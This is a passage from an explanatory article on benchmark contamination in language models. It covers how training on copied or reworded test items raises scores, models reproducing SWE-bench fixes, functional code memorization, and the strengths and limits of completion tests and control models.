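| MuSR (reasoning problems) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on the half it had not trained on as on the half it had, so it cannot simply have memorized the answers and seems to have learned how to solve this kind of problem. The training examples included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which probably helped. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised the score by about 17 points on the trained half but only 2 on the other half, which suggests more memorization.

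Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow if they do not extend to related benchmarks. Olmo 3's score stayed flat on the benchmark they chose to compare with MuSR, but it was close to chance throughout, so the flat score is little evidence that the gains were shallow. Reworded MBPP problems raised the score on a second programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like real learning.

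They also tried to imitate a natural level of contamination. Among the 0.1% of training examples most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40% were reworded versions of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 examples overall. To match this rate, they added four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions to a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained on clean data.

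This setup is only partly realistic. Each question appeared at the natural rate, but together the reworded questions made up 5% of the training set, and the researchers had found no MuSR questions in the Olmo data they searched. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The experiment shows that training on reworded questions can raise scores substantially, but not how much it has raised any model's published scores.

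Exact copies can have an effect of similar size. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. But training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%, so a large rise in score does not by itself indicate contamination.

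### Models that reproduce benchmark solutions

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix for each, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some of the problems.

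The three published examples differ in how much they prove. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to the rule for valid usernames when given only the task's ID, which is strong evidence of memory because the ID contains the project's name but nothing about the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code exactly, but the fix removed those lines. They had been in the project's public source code, so the model could have learned them there without seeing the fix or the benchmark.

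GPT-5.2 had part of the task description, which said the program should not query the database when there is no username. The model produced the two lines that the original fix adds. OpenAI calls this an exact match, but the model put the lines before the step that looks elsewhere for a missing username, while the original fix puts them after it. A good programmer could have guessed most of this from the description.

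OpenAI used another model, GPT-5, to question the three models. GPT-5 had seen the correct fixes and could adjust its approach over 15 turns, although OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems the models could reproduce.

Flawed benchmark problems also provide indirect evidence of recall. Experts found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed. Some tests reject correct fixes unless they use a particular name that is missing from the description. A model that passes such a test may well remember something about the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included the unstated name and roughly which version of the software introduced it.

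OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI found contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses a Claude model to compare each fix with the original and estimate the probability that the fix came from memory. The model looks for signs such as identical comments and ignores similarities that any competent programmer would produce. This is the right comparison, but it relies on one model's estimate of what a programmer would write.

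### Code that does the same thing in other words

A model can also reproduce what a program does without reproducing its text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compared OLMo-3-32B with a copy saved before a late stage of training. The researchers gave both models the first line of Python functions from that stage's training data, along with the code before it.

The trained model completed 1.6% of the functions almost word for word, and the reference model completed 1.2%. The researchers attribute a completion to the late training only if the trained model succeeded and the reference model failed, which was true of 0.5% of the functions. This is slightly more than the 0.4-point difference between the models because the reference model also completed a few functions that the trained model did not. Without the reference model, the researchers might have overestimated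 the effect of the late training threefold.

They then checked whether the models' functions behaved like the originals, even when the code was different. An AI agent wrote about ten test inputs for each function, ran the original and the models' versions on them, and compared the results. Two functions counted as equivalent if they gave the same result on at least 80% of the inputs. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The trained model wrote quite different code with the same values and matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model matched it on none.

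Across four models and five programming languages, 0.3–3.4% of functions were reproduced in behavior but not in wording, and only by the trained model. For OLMo-3-32B, comparing text would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavior test flagged. Python functions that this model reproduced only in behavior averaged 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the late training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. They averaged less than one near-duplicate in wording. The model probably learned what these functions do from many differently worded versions.

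The reference model is not a perfect control. The late training included much more than the tested functions, so it may have made the model better at programming in general. To limit this problem, the study used functions with specific logic, such as business rules, that would be hard to guess.

Programming benchmarks usually test what code does, not how it is worded. Memory of this kind could therefore raise a model's score even when a contamination check finds no matching text.

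### What a successful completion shows

A common test for contamination is to give a model the first part of a benchmark question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) tried this with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One problem asks how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the text before 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, completed the question exactly, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question about *n*.

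Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a mathematical version of the Qwen model completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. Llama's low score shows that the MATH-500 problems are hard to guess, and Qwen's failure on LiveMathBench shows that it isn't good at guessing problems in general. Together, these results make contamination of Qwen's training data by far the best explanation.

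Contamination may help explain an earlier finding by other researchers that Qwen models got better at mathematics even when training rewarded their answers at random. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect on MATH-500, but not on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards helped reliably. They conclude that the random rewards mainly helped the model retrieve what it already remembered. But long arithmetic problems test a different skill from MATH-500, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

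The completion test can also give false alarms. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried it on seven models with 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Half of the problems were newer than all the models, and the other half were newer than most of them. The models never completed a problem exactly when given 40% or 60% of it, but they did so 8.6% of the time when given 80%, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" was left.

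Anand suggests giving the same question to models from other families, and counting a completion only if those models generally do badly. With a looser test that accepts close matches, this reduced the share of MATH-500 problems that looked suspicious from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. But if models in every family trained on the same question, they will all complete it and the comparison will miss the contamination.

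Cooper and colleagues offer a more formal way to compare a completion with guessing. They collect passages that the model cannot have seen but that resemble the suspect passage in source, format and length. They compute how probable the model finds each one, then calculate:

*p* = (1 + number of unseen passages at least as probable as the suspect one) ÷ (1 + number of unseen passages)

Suppose 4 of 999 unseen passages are at least as probable as the suspect passage. Then *p* is 5/1,000, so if the suspect passage were also unseen, it would have only a 0.5% chance of ranking this high. The result depends on how well the unseen passages match the suspect one, and an unseen passage that quotes an older text can distort the comparison.

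This method also handles prompts that reveal the text. If researchers ask a model to repeat a passage in the prompt, it will repeat passages from outside its training data equally well, so *p* will not be low and the result will not be evidence of memorization.

### What a failed completion shows

A failed completion is very weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. In Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test, OLMo 2 32B completed 0.74% of the 50-token suffixes it had trained on and 0.04% of those from later text. If the chance that the model had trained on a passage was 50% before the test, a success multiplies the odds by 0.74/0.04, or 18.5, and raises the chance to about 95%. A failure multiplies the odds by 99.26/99.96 and lowers the chance only to 49.8%.

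More sensitive tests have a similar problem. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tested whether a model predicts sentences from its training data better than altered versions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.60 for ordinary sentences and 0.83 for famous lines, which typically appeared about 1,200 times in the data. The score was flat from 1 to 1,000 copies and rose only above that. Even the higher score may be partly misleading, because changing a word can make a sentence worse as well as unfamiliar.

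Later training can also remove the signs of contamination. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek made by further training the mathematical Qwen model on a stronger model's output. The original Qwen model completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems in Wu and colleagues' test, but the DeepSeek version completed 2.6%. The further training may have erased the memory of the problems, or the model may still benefit from that memory without being able to recite them. Anand treats the result as consistent with hidden contamination but not proof of it.

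The completion test can also miss training on reworded questions. A model that learned to solve a problem from a paraphrase may be unable to reproduce the original wording, even though the paraphrase raised its benchmark score.

### Control models and new questions

A control model provides the most direct evidence. Researchers can use it to compare benchmark scores as well as completions, so they can measure the effect of contamination even when the contaminated model doesn't reproduce the text verbatim. But the control's training data must exclude the text in every form, and Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how hard that is to do.

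*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added chosen documents to the training of one OLMo 2 model and left them out of a control, then gave both models the same later training in the same order. To make sure that other documents were new to the models, the researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data and replaced 156 candidates that shared at least 40 consecutive words with it. They acknowledge that shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases may remain.

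Outsiders cannot train a control version of a commercial model, so the best alternative is usually to test it on questions written after its training. This rules out exact copies in the training data without a search. It also reduces how much the model can benefit from having seen paraphrases, unless the new questions repeat old problems. Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest.

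A lower score on new questions shows that the old score was inflated only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. One way to check this is to test a second model that could not have trained on either set. If it scores equally well on both, but the suspect model does much better on the old set, contamination is the likely reason, even if the suspect model can't recite any of the questions.
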